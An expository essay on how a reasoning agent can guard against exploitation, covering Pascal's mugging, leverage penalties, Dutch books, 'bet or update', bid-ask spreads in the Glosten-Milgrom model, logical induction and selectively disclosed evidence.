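An agent that applies a leverage penalty can still conclude that it is important. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could one day support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have lived on Earth so far. The penalty makes the prior probability of being one of those people about 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. According to Yudkowsky, the eyes send the brain about a megabit a second. One look around an ordinary room on Earth supplies enough evidence if almost nobody except Earth's early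 inhabitants has that experience.

That also means a leverage penalty gives little protection against muggers whose claims stay within the known universe. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the dialogue to a pub, where a stranger tries to get a free pint out of one of Pascal's descendants. He claims no magic and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. The descendant already has the 226 bits, so most of the penalty is gone before the stranger speaks. Yudkowsky answers that people who really are in such a position should expect to find chances of doing good that aren't tiny, and should take those instead.

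### The cost in evidence

The table shows how many bits of evidence an agent needs before it gives a claim even odds, assuming each claim takes 100 bits to describe.

| Stakes (X) | Complexity penalty alone | 1/X | 1/X² | 1/X and complexity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| 10^80 | 100 | 266 | 532 | 366 |
| Googolplex | 100 | 3.3 × 10^100 | 6.6 × 10^100 | 3.3 × 10^100 |

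For claims of size up to 10^80, learning slows only modestly for anyone with good eyesight. Above about 10^30, Yudkowsky's combination also slows learning less than 1/X² does, and unlike 1/X², it gives a finite total.

An agent could not gather enough evidence in a lifetime to accept a claim involving a googolplex. Receiving a megabit a second for a hundred years would give it about 3 × 10^15 bits, and even if each were a full bit of evidence, it would need about 10^85 times as many. Yudkowsky suggests a much higher ceiling on the evidence one life could supply, equal to about 3.3 × 10^26 bits, but that is still too low by a factor of 10^74.

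Better senses wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could be hallucinating. The likelihood ratio of an experience can't be higher than one divided by the chance of having that experience when the claim is false. If one person in a billion would at some point hallucinate a particular miracle, then seeing the miracle provides at most 30 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky gives the example of all of a person's neurons randomly rearranging themselves in a way that fakes the evidence. The chance of this is extremely small, but much larger than one in a googolplex.

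### The man who could not believe the sky

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* borrows J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magic to describe an agent that can't notice magic because its prior forbids it. A shabby man asks the agent for five dollars and promises to save a googolplex lives. The agent declines because it puts its chance of affecting so many people at about one in a googolplex. The man's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a hole edged with blue fire opens in the sky. Through the hole, the agent sees a figure at a console with a green button. People in the next street scream, so they can evidently see it too.

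The agent still declines. It is willing to believe that the man has extraordinary powers, but not that he will save a googolplex people, because believing that would take about a googol bits of evidence. The man then vanishes with the button.

A few days later, the same agent is working at a physics institute when a colleague brings it a set of simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent works out that, if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex lives. People alive today could prevent all of those lives by destroying themselves, so each of them would have enormous leverage over the future. The agent therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

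The physicist's case is worse than the mugger's, because nobody is trying to cheat anyone. The agent chose its prior to resist swindlers, but the prior also makes it reject honest measurements. In practice, the agent would probably accept the equations for everything telescopes can see, but assume that some unknown obstacle stops anyone from using dark energy in this way. Describing an obstacle takes perhaps a few hundred bits, which is negligible compared with a googol. If experiments ruled out one obstacle, the agent would believe in another, and this could continue indefinitely.

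### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Yudkowsky later noticed that the agent in the story had stopped its calculation too early. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion to one, it raises the probability that the man is telling the truth from 1/N to a billion divided by N. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected billion lives, so the agent should hand over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the man is lying. The answer would be the same if he had promised a far larger number, because the amount the agent is willing to pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise.

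This is quite a good defence against exploitation. The mugger can no longer gain anything by adding arrows to his number, and has to produce evidence that honest people produce more often than swindlers do. But the agent's beliefs are still wrong. Suppose a river gauge gives 15 bits of evidence that a flood is coming, and the agent has a 1/X prior. If 1,000 people live downstream, the agent believes in the flood with a probability of about 97 percent. If a million people live there, the same gauge reading gives a probability of about 3 percent.

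The agent will evacuate the valley in both cases, since the expected number of people in danger is about 970 in the first and 32,000 in the second. But anyone who asks it whether a flood is coming will get a bad answer. The stake penalty that protects the agent from exploitation also makes it easier to deceive, because someone who wants it to disbelieve the warning only has to convince it that more people live downstream.

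Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that pays up while saying that the payment is almost certainly useless. He suggested that an agent with limited computing power should instead revise the prior. If it had given a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then saw evidence of 10 billion to one in its favour, it should suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks or that 10^-100 was a mistake, rather than simply move to 10^-90. If he saw the hole in the sky, Yudkowsky would admit that he had been wrong about the probability, pay the five dollars, and listen carefully.

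The mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that if the agent knows it would take him seriously after seeing the hole in the sky, it should take him a little seriously now. Suppose the agent thinks it has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the hole, and would then give his claim a 1 percent chance. The claim must already have a probability of at least 10^-11, which is far too high for the agent to resist a promise of a googolplex lives. Yudkowsky accepts that his agent is inconsistent and attributes this to its limited computing power. He compares it to someone who gives a theorem even odds, then raises the estimate on hearing a helpful lemma, because the lemma reveals what the person's own axioms imply. He says a real hole in the sky would likewise show the agent that it had reasoned wrongly about its prior, but merely imagining one would not.

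The comparison is limited, since a person can think about a lemma without any new observation. Yudkowsky also concedes that he has not fully specified how the revision would work. Until somebody does, an opponent who can stage a good enough spectacle can get around the prior by triggering the revision. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and defends refusal as a policy that discourages muggers. It still favors paying after the sky opens, because such a display must cost more than five dollars and a liar would lose money on it. But this argument works only if the mugger asks for less than the display costs.

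*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

### Should beliefs depend on what is at stake?

The flood example suggests a general objection, since the number of people downstream has nothing to do with whether it has rained in the hills. Yudkowsky takes this seriously because he thinks probabilities should describe the world, so he asks what kind of world would make his combined penalty accurate. His best guess is one in which every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe would have a share of reality that depends on how simple it is, and that share would be divided among everything in it. A person in a universe of N people would then have 1/N of that universe's share. He calls what is being divided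 "magical reality fluid" to make clear that he is confused about it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more practical defence in a 2011 post, *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He bases the prior on experience of how actions usually turn out. Most have modest effects, so an agent should scale down a huge estimate that rests on thin evidence. On this view, a larger promise is less credible for the same reason that a report of a three-metre-tall man is less credible than one of a two-metre-tall man.

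As an invented example, suppose that the effects of actions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a mugger's estimate of X has a margin of error as large as X. The usual formula for combining the two gives an adjusted estimate of X/(1 + X²). A promise of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1 and 1,000 to 0.001, so above 1, larger promises lead to smaller adjusted estimates.

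The bell curve provides most of this protection, but it means the agent needs a great deal of evidence to accept a large effect. An effect of 10 starts about 72 bits behind an effect of zero, and an effect of 100 starts about 7,200 bits behind. Under 1/X the gaps are roughly 3 and 7 bits. Experience might justify one curve over the other for promises of 10 or 100, because people can check how often those come true. Nobody has records of promises of 10^80, so the shape of the curve at that size is a guess. Karnofsky's argument therefore seems most trustworthy for everyday claims, although the agent needs it least for those.

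Hanson's argument doesn't depend on records, but Alex Mennen argues in *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* that it fails for another reason. Mennen's example is a universe containing N copies of the agent, where a real wizard approaches one copy and will kill the others if that copy refuses to pay. All the copies think alike, so the agent can regard itself as choosing a policy for all of them. The agent then has enormous influence without any coincidence, and paying looks like the right policy.

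Defenders of the penalty answer that the N copies might live in a universe with no wizards and the usual number of swindlers. Such a universe is much more probable, and in it a policy of paying costs a huge number of copies five dollars each. Mennen replies with a universe of N² copies, where N of them meet real wizards who each control N lives. The defenders can answer with N² copies and no wizards, Mennen can move on to N³, and so on. Each reply reverses whether the agent should pay, and Mennen compares the result to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no value.

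Mennen argues that nothing in Hanson's argument makes the expected number of people finite. If it is infinite and every life counts equally, expected utility still doesn't converge. A complexity penalty doesn't obviously help, because N³ takes hardly more bits to describe than N. He also notes that the leverage penalty depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, someone who finds himself alive should consider a universe with N times as many people N times more probable. That factor of N cancels the 1/N chance of being the person with the leverage, so the penalty disappears.

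This seems a sound criticism of Hanson's argument on its own. If Yudkowsky is right that each universe has a fixed share of reality to divide up, adding copies doesn't add weight, and Mennen agrees that the sums would then converge. But Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that universes have such fixed shares.

### Repairs that leave the prior alone

Mennen prefers to change the utility function. If no outcome can be worth more than some limit, the expected value of a promise can't exceed that limit multiplied by the probability that the promise is kept. Bostrom's Pascal would have been safe if no future could be worth more to him than 10 quadrillion happy days. At a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer would then have been worth one day, exactly as much as Pascal would have given up. A bounded utility function doesn't impair learning, because it leaves the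 agent's beliefs unchanged. The physicist could still accept her colleague's equations after a normal amount of evidence.

The drawback of bounding utility is in how the agent acts on its beliefs. Suppose it values saving n lives at n/(n + 1 billion), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Saving a trillion lives for certain is then worth about 0.999, while a 99.8 percent chance of saving a googolplex lives is worth less than 0.998. The agent therefore saves the trillion and leaves almost all of the googolplex to die, to avoid a 0.2 percent risk of saving no one.

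Another repair is to ignore any probability below some threshold, say one in a million. This also doesn't alter the agent's beliefs, and the agent can still change its mind if evidence raises the claim's probability above the threshold. But suppose a rescue has slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. If a small extra danger lowered that chance to just below the threshold, the agent would treat the rescue as worthless, however many lives it could save.

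A threshold also gives opponents a new way to exploit the agent. An insurer could write a policy with 20,000 exclusions, each with a one in two million chance of applying. Together they leave the customer uncovered about 1 percent of the time, but a customer who compares each one with the threshold will ignore them all. To avoid this, the agent has to add up related risks before comparing the total with the threshold, and it needs a rule for deciding which risks are related.

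Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, because every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, one should give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Under a timid theory, one may pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. Staying at home for fear of traffic until the toilet paper ran out would be too timid, and borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark for a party, relying on a lottery ticket to repay it, would be reckless.

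*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* opens with God giving a dying person a ticket for some extra life. The holder can swap it for a ticket that is 1 percent less likely to work but gives ten times as much life, and can repeat this kind of swap. Each trade looks sensible, but after 5,000 of them the holder has about one chance in 10^22 of living 10^5,000 times as long, and will almost certainly die that night. It is reckless to make every trade and stand by the result, but timid to stop at some point, because stopping means turning down ten times as much life to avoid a slightly higher risk. Bounded utility and a threshold are both timid in this sense, since they work by stopping the trades somewhere.

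A person might also approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. An opponent could then sell that person the first ticket back for a fee and repeat the series, collecting a fee each time.

Given these drawbacks, some people would still rather adjust the prior. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken is the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. Such an agent can be as reckless in principle as Bostrom's Pascal and still keep its wallet, because it never believes that anyone is really offering it the last ticket. The post admits that the agent would still take some long shots, and that it might one day meet evidence for a large effect. It could follow that evidence if the stakes were 10^80, but if they were a googolplex, it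 would be unable to believe what it saw, as in the hole in the sky example.

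## Bets offered by someone who knows more

Pascal's mugger has to make an enormous promise to get five dollars. Someone who knows more than the agent about a coin or an election can expect to profit from offering it an ordinary bet. Coherent probabilities protect the agent from bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't protect it from someone better informed, as the bet on the biased coin showed.

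### What coherence protects against

A Dutch book is a set of bets that costs one side money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial also to degree 0.51. The agent will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. A bookmaker who knows what the agent will pay can sell it both tickets for $1.02 without knowing whether the statement is true. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent is certain to lose two cents.

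The encyclopedia's longer article, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, shows how to build such a set against a violation of each axiom of probability, using only bets that look fair to the agent on their own. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if an agent's betting prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. (Their proofs restrict the allowable bets, for example to a finite number.)

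Coherence doesn't slow learning from honest evidence, since the agent may still start from any coherent prior. But it is hard to achieve because, on the usual reading, the axioms require certainty about every truth of logic, including those nobody has yet proved. According to the article, an incoherent agent can also avoid the loss by refusing to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it.

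### A coin that someone has seen

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. The agent gives heads a probability of 50 percent and will bet 10 on either side at even money. An opponent who has peeked under the cup picks the winning side, and the agent loses 10 every time they play. This is consistent with the converse theorem, because the opponent bets on heads in some rounds and on tails in others. The theorem rules out only a set of bets on which the agent would lose however the coin had landed.

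The founders of the betting approach to probability saw this difficulty. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, quotes de Finetti's admission that people who accept bets against someone may have better information than that person, or even know the outcome. Morris also quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that proposing a bet to someone may change their opinion.

Ramsey meant this as a problem for measuring beliefs, but it also suggests a defence. The agent can treat the offer as evidence, and ask how probable tails is given that this person has offered this bet. Suppose the bet pays the agent 11 on tails and costs it 10 on heads. A share m of the people who might offer it have peeked, and they offer it only when the coin shows heads. The rest offer it regardless. The offer is then certain if the coin shows heads and has a probability of 1 − m if it shows tails, so it favours heads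 by a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − m). Accepting pays on average only if

$$11(1-m) > 10$$

which means that m has to be below one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If the bet paid 20 instead of 11, the agent could accept as long as fewer than half of the possible offerers had peeked.

To protect itself in this way, the agent needs a prior for why people offer bets, in which offers depend on what the offerer knows. It can keep its prior for the coin unchanged. If it treats the offer and the coin as unrelated, it will lose money even though its 50 percent estimate is right on average.

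### Bet or update

LessWrong's page on betting recommends a rule that forum members call "bet or update". An agent offered a bet should generally either accept it or change its beliefs until the bet looks unprofitable. *Kelly Bet or Update?* presents the rule as a compromise between two traditions. One treats a probability as a willingness to bet, and the other holds that honest, rational people who trust one another should not keep disagreeing.

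Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 30 on tails and loses 10 on heads. If the agent gives tails a 50 percent chance, the bet is worth 10 on average, so to refuse it the agent must lower that probability to 25 percent or less. Lowering it to 25 percent moves the odds of tails from 1:1 to 1:3, as if the agent had received about 1.6 bits of evidence against tails.

The rule stops an agent from ignoring what better-informed people's offers reveal and losing money to them as a result. But it can also make the agent easier to deceive. Rischel (2019) points out in *Bets and updating* that someone who responds to every five-cent bet by adopting the other person's odds and refusing the bet is hard to exploit by betting but very easy to fool.

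An offer provides good evidence only if bluffing is expensive. A person who thinks the coin is fair would lose 10 on average if the agent accepted the bet of 30 against 10. If the agent accepts one such offer in ten, each bluff costs him 1 on average. If the agent always refuses but still updates on the offer, he can move its beliefs by 1.6 bits for free, and further by offering longer odds. The agent should therefore update more when the offerer has more to lose. Rischel similarly says that a large bet probably comes from someone with a fair amount of information, and that how far the agent should move depends on how much information its own estimate is based on.

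A refusal may also reflect suspicion of a trick. The agent might still think the coin is fair but doubt that the stranger will pay. If he would default with probability w, the bet is worth

$$0.5 \times (1-w) \times 30 - 0.5 \times 10$$

which is negative when w is above two thirds. An agent that distrusts him that much can refuse and remain at 50 percent. The LessWrong page accepts doubt about payment as a practical exception to the rule.

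This objection seems right, but refusing the bet still commits the agent to a low probability for "the coin shows tails and I get paid". The agent can reach that low probability by doubting either part. If a trusted third party holds both stakes, the agent can no longer justify refusing by doubting that it will be paid. If it suspects that the stranger has swapped the coin for a two-headed one, it has a reason to lower its probability of tails.

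The rule also doesn't always tell an agent which way to update. In the discussion of *Kelly Bet or Update?*, a commenter imagines a pot of gold behind one of a million doors. The host takes the right door and two others at random, picks one of the three, and offers an even bet that the gold is behind it. The agent should refuse because it would lose two times in three, even though its probability for that door has risen from one in a million to one in three, a gain of about 19 bits. Another commenter replies that the gain comes from the host pointing to the door, and that the offer itself might be further evidence. The probability drops to about zero if the host offers the bet only when he knows the agent will lose, but stays at one in three if he makes the same offer whichever door he has picked.

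### How much to stake

People can satisfy the rule with token bets, and *Kelly Bet or Update?* objects to this. It proposes using the Kelly formula, which tells a gambler what fraction of his money to stake if he wants the logarithm of his wealth to grow as fast as possible. The fraction is the expected net winnings divided by the net winnings if the bet succeeds. An agent that gives an event 50 percent and can win 20 by risking 10 would stake

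$$\frac{0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 10}{20} = 25\%$$

of its money. Few people would, and many investors who use the formula stake only some set fraction of what it recommends.

A commenter observed that this caution amounts to a partial update. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount is the same as averaging one's own estimate with the market's, weighted 25 percent to 75 percent, and staking the full Kelly amount on the result. In the example, the odds imply a probability of one third, so the weighted average with one's own estimate of 50 percent is 37.5 percent. At that probability, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 6.25 percent of the bankroll, a quarter of the original stake.

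Someone who makes small bets can admit, without saying so, that the other person may know better. Another commenter adds that most bets a person is offered come from someone who has thought about them more, and that making many small bets is also a way to gather information. Small bets let an agent learn, at little financial risk, how often the people offering it bets are informed, as long as informed people don't save their knowledge for larger stakes.

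### Omega and Omicron

Rischel's post describes two opponents who defeat the simple version of "bet or update". The agent gives each of two candidates a 50 percent chance of winning tomorrow's election. A stranger offers to pay it 20 dollars if the first candidate wins, in return for 10 if the second does. The stranger is either Omega or Omicron, two superintelligences that can each predict both the election and the agent's responses.

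Omega mainly wants money, so it offers the bet that will earn it the most among those the agent will accept. Omicron mainly wants the agent to believe something false, so it searches for bets that the agent will refuse and that will make the agent update strongly in the wrong direction.

Suppose the second candidate is going to win. If the agent accepts bets that look good at 50 percent, Omega offers it a bet on the first candidate and collects 10 dollars, or as much as the agent is willing to risk. If the agent instead refuses such bets and updates on the offer, Omicron offers it a bet on the second candidate at 999 to 1. The agent turns down this bet, which it would have won, and concludes that the second candidate has at most one chance in 1,000. The next day, its log loss is about nine bits higher than if it had stayed at 50 percent.

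One commenter says that ordinary reasoning still applies if the agent asks how likely the stranger is to be Omega or Omicron. The agent would win a bet with Omicron, so at 2 to 1 it should accept if the chance of Omicron is above one third. But that chance depends on the agent's policy. An agent that would accept meets only Omega, whose bet it should refuse, and one that would refuse and update meets only Omicron, whose bet it should accept.

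The remaining option is to ignore the offer, so the agent refuses the bet and stays at 50 percent. Rischel ends with the agent in the perplexing position of believing that the bet is probably extremely good but not wanting to take it. By its own estimate, the agent gives up 5 dollars by refusing a 10-dollar bet.

Another commenter replies that the situation would never arise. If the predictors are good enough, they know that the agent will neither accept nor update, so neither will approach it. (A third doubts that such predictors are possible, since the agent might try to simulate them while they simulate it. The reply is that they don't have to predict every conceivable program, and being right with high probability is enough.)

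The reply works if the agent meets only Omega. But if it also meets people who know no more about the election than it does, ignoring their offers means missing profitable bets. Each 2-to-1 bet from such a person earns the agent half its stake on average, while each bet from Omega loses the whole stake. With equal stakes, accepting every bet is profitable on average if these people's offers outnumber Omega's by more than two to one. An agent that ignores offers also learns nothing from an honest friend who has seen the early returns.

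The agent can keep the two predictors away only if it also ignores offers from people who mean no harm. Suppose it tried to ignore only the predictors. It might reason that they would not bother to approach an agent that ignores them, so anyone who makes an offer must be someone else, and then respond normally. But the predictors would foresee that it responds to offers, and they would approach it.

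### The dealer's way out

Professional bookmakers face a milder version of this problem. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer commenting on Rischel's post, says that bookmakers constantly worry about losing to informed bettors but also want to learn from their bets, so they limit these bettors to small amounts and adjust their odds in response.

A dealer in shares can do something similar with his prices. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) show how in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, using a model that separates the danger of informed customers from every other cost of doing business. The dealer posts an ask, the price at which he will sell one share, and a bid, the price at which he will buy one. A customer arrives and buys, sells or leaves, and the dealer can then change his prices. Some customers know what the share will be worth. Others trade for reasons such as a lost job or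 a promotion, and the dealer can't tell which kind he is facing. Competition keeps his expected profit at zero.

To simplify their example, suppose the share will be worth either 0 or 1, with even odds. A share m of customers know which, and buy if it is 1 and sell if it is 0. The others buy or sell with equal probability. If the share is worth 1, the next customer buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it is worth 0, he buys with probability (1 − m)/2. From even odds, a purchase therefore raises the probability that the share is worth 1 to (1 + m)/2, and a sale lowers it to (1 − m)/2. The break-even prices are exactly these:

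$$\text{ask} = \frac{1+m}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bid} = \frac{1-m}{2}$$

If 20 percent of customers are informed, the dealer sells at 0.6 and buys at 0.4. Out of every 100 customers, on average 10 are informed buyers, who each gain 0.4, and 40 are uninformed buyers, who each pay 0.1 more than the share is worth on average. The dealer loses 4 to the informed buyers and makes 4 from the uninformed ones, so he breaks even on buyers, and likewise on sellers.

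The dealer both bets and updates. Before he trades, he works out what he would believe if the customer bought, and makes that his price. Glosten and Milgrom describe this as a dealer who never regrets a trade after making it. (An agent that uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one may also leave a gap between its buying and selling prices, for a different reason.)

### What the dealer learns and who pays

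Each purchase multiplies the dealer's odds that the share is worth 1 by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and each sale divides them by the same number. When m is 20 percent, the factor is 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. If he starts from even odds, one purchase moves them to 3 to 2, so he raises his bid to 0.5 and his ask to about 0.69. The table shows how many trades he needs on average, from the same start, to reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth.

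| Informed customers | Bid | Ask | Uninformed customer's average loss on the first trade | Average trades to reach 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 350 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 90 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 23 |

Here protection doesn't slow learning the way a stake penalty does. The dealer learns from the customers who cost him money, and without them he could trade at 0.5 forever and learn nothing. The uninformed customers pay for his protection through part of the gap between bid and ask. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, call this part the adverse-selection component, because some of the dealer's customers trade when they know his price is wrong. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement that a wider gap reduces the dealer's losses to informed customers and increases his gains from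 the others.

Uninformed customers aren't necessarily better off when fewer customers are informed. Glosten and Milgrom find that cutting informed customers from 20 percent of the total to 10 percent roughly halves the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices at any given level of the dealer's belief, but the dealer takes about four times as long to learn the share's value. If there is enough trading for the dealer to learn the value in both cases, the average gap over the whole period is about twice as wide at 10 percent.

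The dealer is also much harder to deceive than someone who refuses bets and adopts the other side's odds. An opponent who wants to convince him, at odds of more than 1,000 to 1, that a worthless share is worth 1 must buy 18 shares at rising prices. Even if nobody sells in the meantime, the opponent loses about 16.5. Omicron might pay that, since it cares more about deceiving the agent than about money, but a bluffer seeking profit would not.

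This assumes that the dealer knows what share of his customers are informed. If he believes 20 percent are and the true figure is 40 percent, he loses an average of 0.1 per trade at his opening prices. He also learns less than he should from each order. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that an unexpectedly high volume of trade should make him raise his estimate, which would widen the gap between his buying and selling prices.

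A dealer who raises his ask to protect himself from informed customers can also drive away the uninformed customers whose trades cover his losses. Suppose half of the uninformed customers would buy at 0.5, and that this fraction falls linearly to zero at a price of 1. Under Glosten and Milgrom's break-even condition, the ask is then 1/(2(1 − m)), where m is the fraction of customers who are informed. The ask is 0.625 when 20 percent are informed and about 0.83 when 40 percent are. At 50 percent it reaches 1, so no uninformed customer buys and the dealer cannot recover his losses.

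If both sides of a market close like this, the dealer also stops learning, because he learns only from trades. Glosten and Milgrom show that the market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way. They suggest that everyone could be better off if the dealer accepted losses on some early trades, in effect paying for information, and recovered them on others. A bookmaker pays for information in this way when he takes small bets from people he expects to lose to.

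### Opponents who study the record

The dealer can calculate his prices exactly, but an agent that must assign probabilities to mathematical statements cannot always do so. It may sensibly give an unproved conjecture 50 percent and still violate coherence, which requires logical truths to have probability 1. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces coherence with a standard that a computer program can meet.

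*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) treats an agent's probabilities as daily prices for statements. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and each day a separate process proves more statements. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at the agent's prices. It exploits the agent if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" roughly means that the time needed to work out the trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, although the paper notes that the exact limit is not crucial.

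Suppose an agent's price for a conjecture keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. A trader can buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, gaining 0.2 per cycle whether or not the conjecture is true. If the swings never stop, his total gain has no limit, so an agent that meets the criterion must eventually settle on a price. The criterion therefore requires learning, because the agent has to correct any habit that lets someone profit forever.

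The criterion gives no guarantee about any single bet. A trader who wins a million on the first day and then stops has made a limited gain, so he has not exploited the agent in the paper's sense. The same is true if he stops after a thousand such wins, and the criterion sets no deadline for the wins to end. The agent's losses to any one efficient trader with bounded risk are finite, but they could still be more than the agent can afford.

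The criterion also does not cover traders who know things that no efficient program could calculate. Someone who looks under the cup before betting on each toss of a real coin can win forever, because his trades depend on what he saw. To guard against him, the agent needs something like the dealer's estimate of how many customers have peeked.

Rupert (2018), in *No, I won't go there*, proposes using the idea behind logical induction against Pascal's mugger. An agent might notice that a habit of accepting such arguments would make it exploitable, and think for longer before acting on one. Rupert offers this as a research project, and the logical induction criterion would not by itself make the agent refuse the first mugger. The agent could give him everything it owns and still satisfy the criterion, provided that its losses to any efficient trader do not grow without limit.

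## Evidence chosen by an interested party

Unlike an opponent who offers bets, one who only supplies evidence doesn't have to risk his own money, because the agent is the one who acts. He can mislead the agent with genuine results, like a tester who shows a blood donor only the positive results, so the agent has to ask why it is seeing this report and not another.

### What the host would have done otherwise

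In the Monty Hall puzzle, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers a switch to door 2. The host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he picks at random in that case, he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1. His choice is therefore one bit of evidence for door 2, and a contestant who switches wins two times in three. A contestant who simply crosses out door 3 ignores this evidence and thinks doors 1 and 2 are equally likely.

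Suppose instead that the contestant had asked whether the car was behind door 3, and the host had to answer truthfully. The contestant learns the same fact, that door 3 hides a goat. But the host would have answered "no" whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so this time the two doors are equally likely to hide the car.

*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) explains that crossing out is correct exactly when the report was equally probable under every possibility it leaves open. This is always true if the possible reports never overlap, as with "yes" and "no", but rarely true if they do. The host's two possible reports, "not door 2" and "not door 3", both leave door 1 open, so however he chooses between them, crossing out can't be correct for both.

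The contestant therefore needs a prior for the host's habits as well as one for the car's location. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, doors 1 and 2 are equally likely after he opens it. If he opens door 2 whenever he can, his opening door 3 reveals that the car is behind door 2. A contestant who knows nothing about the host's preference can only say, once door 3 is open, that the probability of door 1 is between zero and one half, so switching can't lower the chance of winning. Always switching is also the best strategy in the worst case, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) notes.

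In the Monty Hall problem, the advice to switch depends on the rule that the host must open a door. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* also considers a host who may leave them all closed. If that host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car, everyone who switches loses.

A source's habits are hard to learn from its reports alone. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a proof that no set of reports, however large, can rule out the condition that makes crossing out correct. One of their examples is a drug trial in which some patients drop out. The researchers can count the dropouts and measure everyone else, but they can't tell from those figures whether the drug worked equally well on the people who left. To find out, they have to trace the dropouts. Similarly, a record of the doors a host opened is of little use unless it also includes where the car was.

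Sometimes the agent can't list the reports it might have received until one arrives. Grünwald and Halpern suggest that ignoring the report often works better than ruling out the possibilities it contradicts. An agent that ignores the report gives up whatever it could have learned from an honest source.

### Treating silence as bad news

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he has withheld something. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

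Suppose products come in ten equally common grades, and every seller has a certificate stating his product's grade. If buyers assumed that a product without a visible certificate was average, at 5.5, sellers of grades 6 to 10 would show their certificates. The remaining products would average 3, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 would show theirs too. The average would then fall to 2, so sellers of grade 3 would disclose, and then to 1.5, so sellers of grade 2 would as well. Only sellers of grade 1 would have nothing to gain from showing their certificates.

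Milgrom's proof is more direct. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. If some reports left a higher estimate, the buyer's estimates would be too high on average, which can't happen if the buyer understands the salesman's strategy and updates correctly.

The buyer has to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. In this model, the buyer loses nothing by doing so, because salesmen respond by disclosing everything and the buyer never undervalues a product.

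Bertomeu shows that this unravelling, which gives Milgrom's buyer full information, is equivalent to the breakdown of a lemons market. In such a market, owners of good used cars refuse to sell at the average price, which lowers the average and drives out owners of middling cars.

It stops working if buyers can't tell whether a seller has anything to hide. Milgrom mentions this case but does not analyse it. Suppose that half of the sellers have no certificate and can't prove it, and that their products are spread evenly over the ten grades. Buyers who reason correctly will value a product without a visible certificate at about 4.6. Sellers with certificates for grades 1 to 4 will hide them, and buyers will overvalue these sellers' products by about two grades on average.

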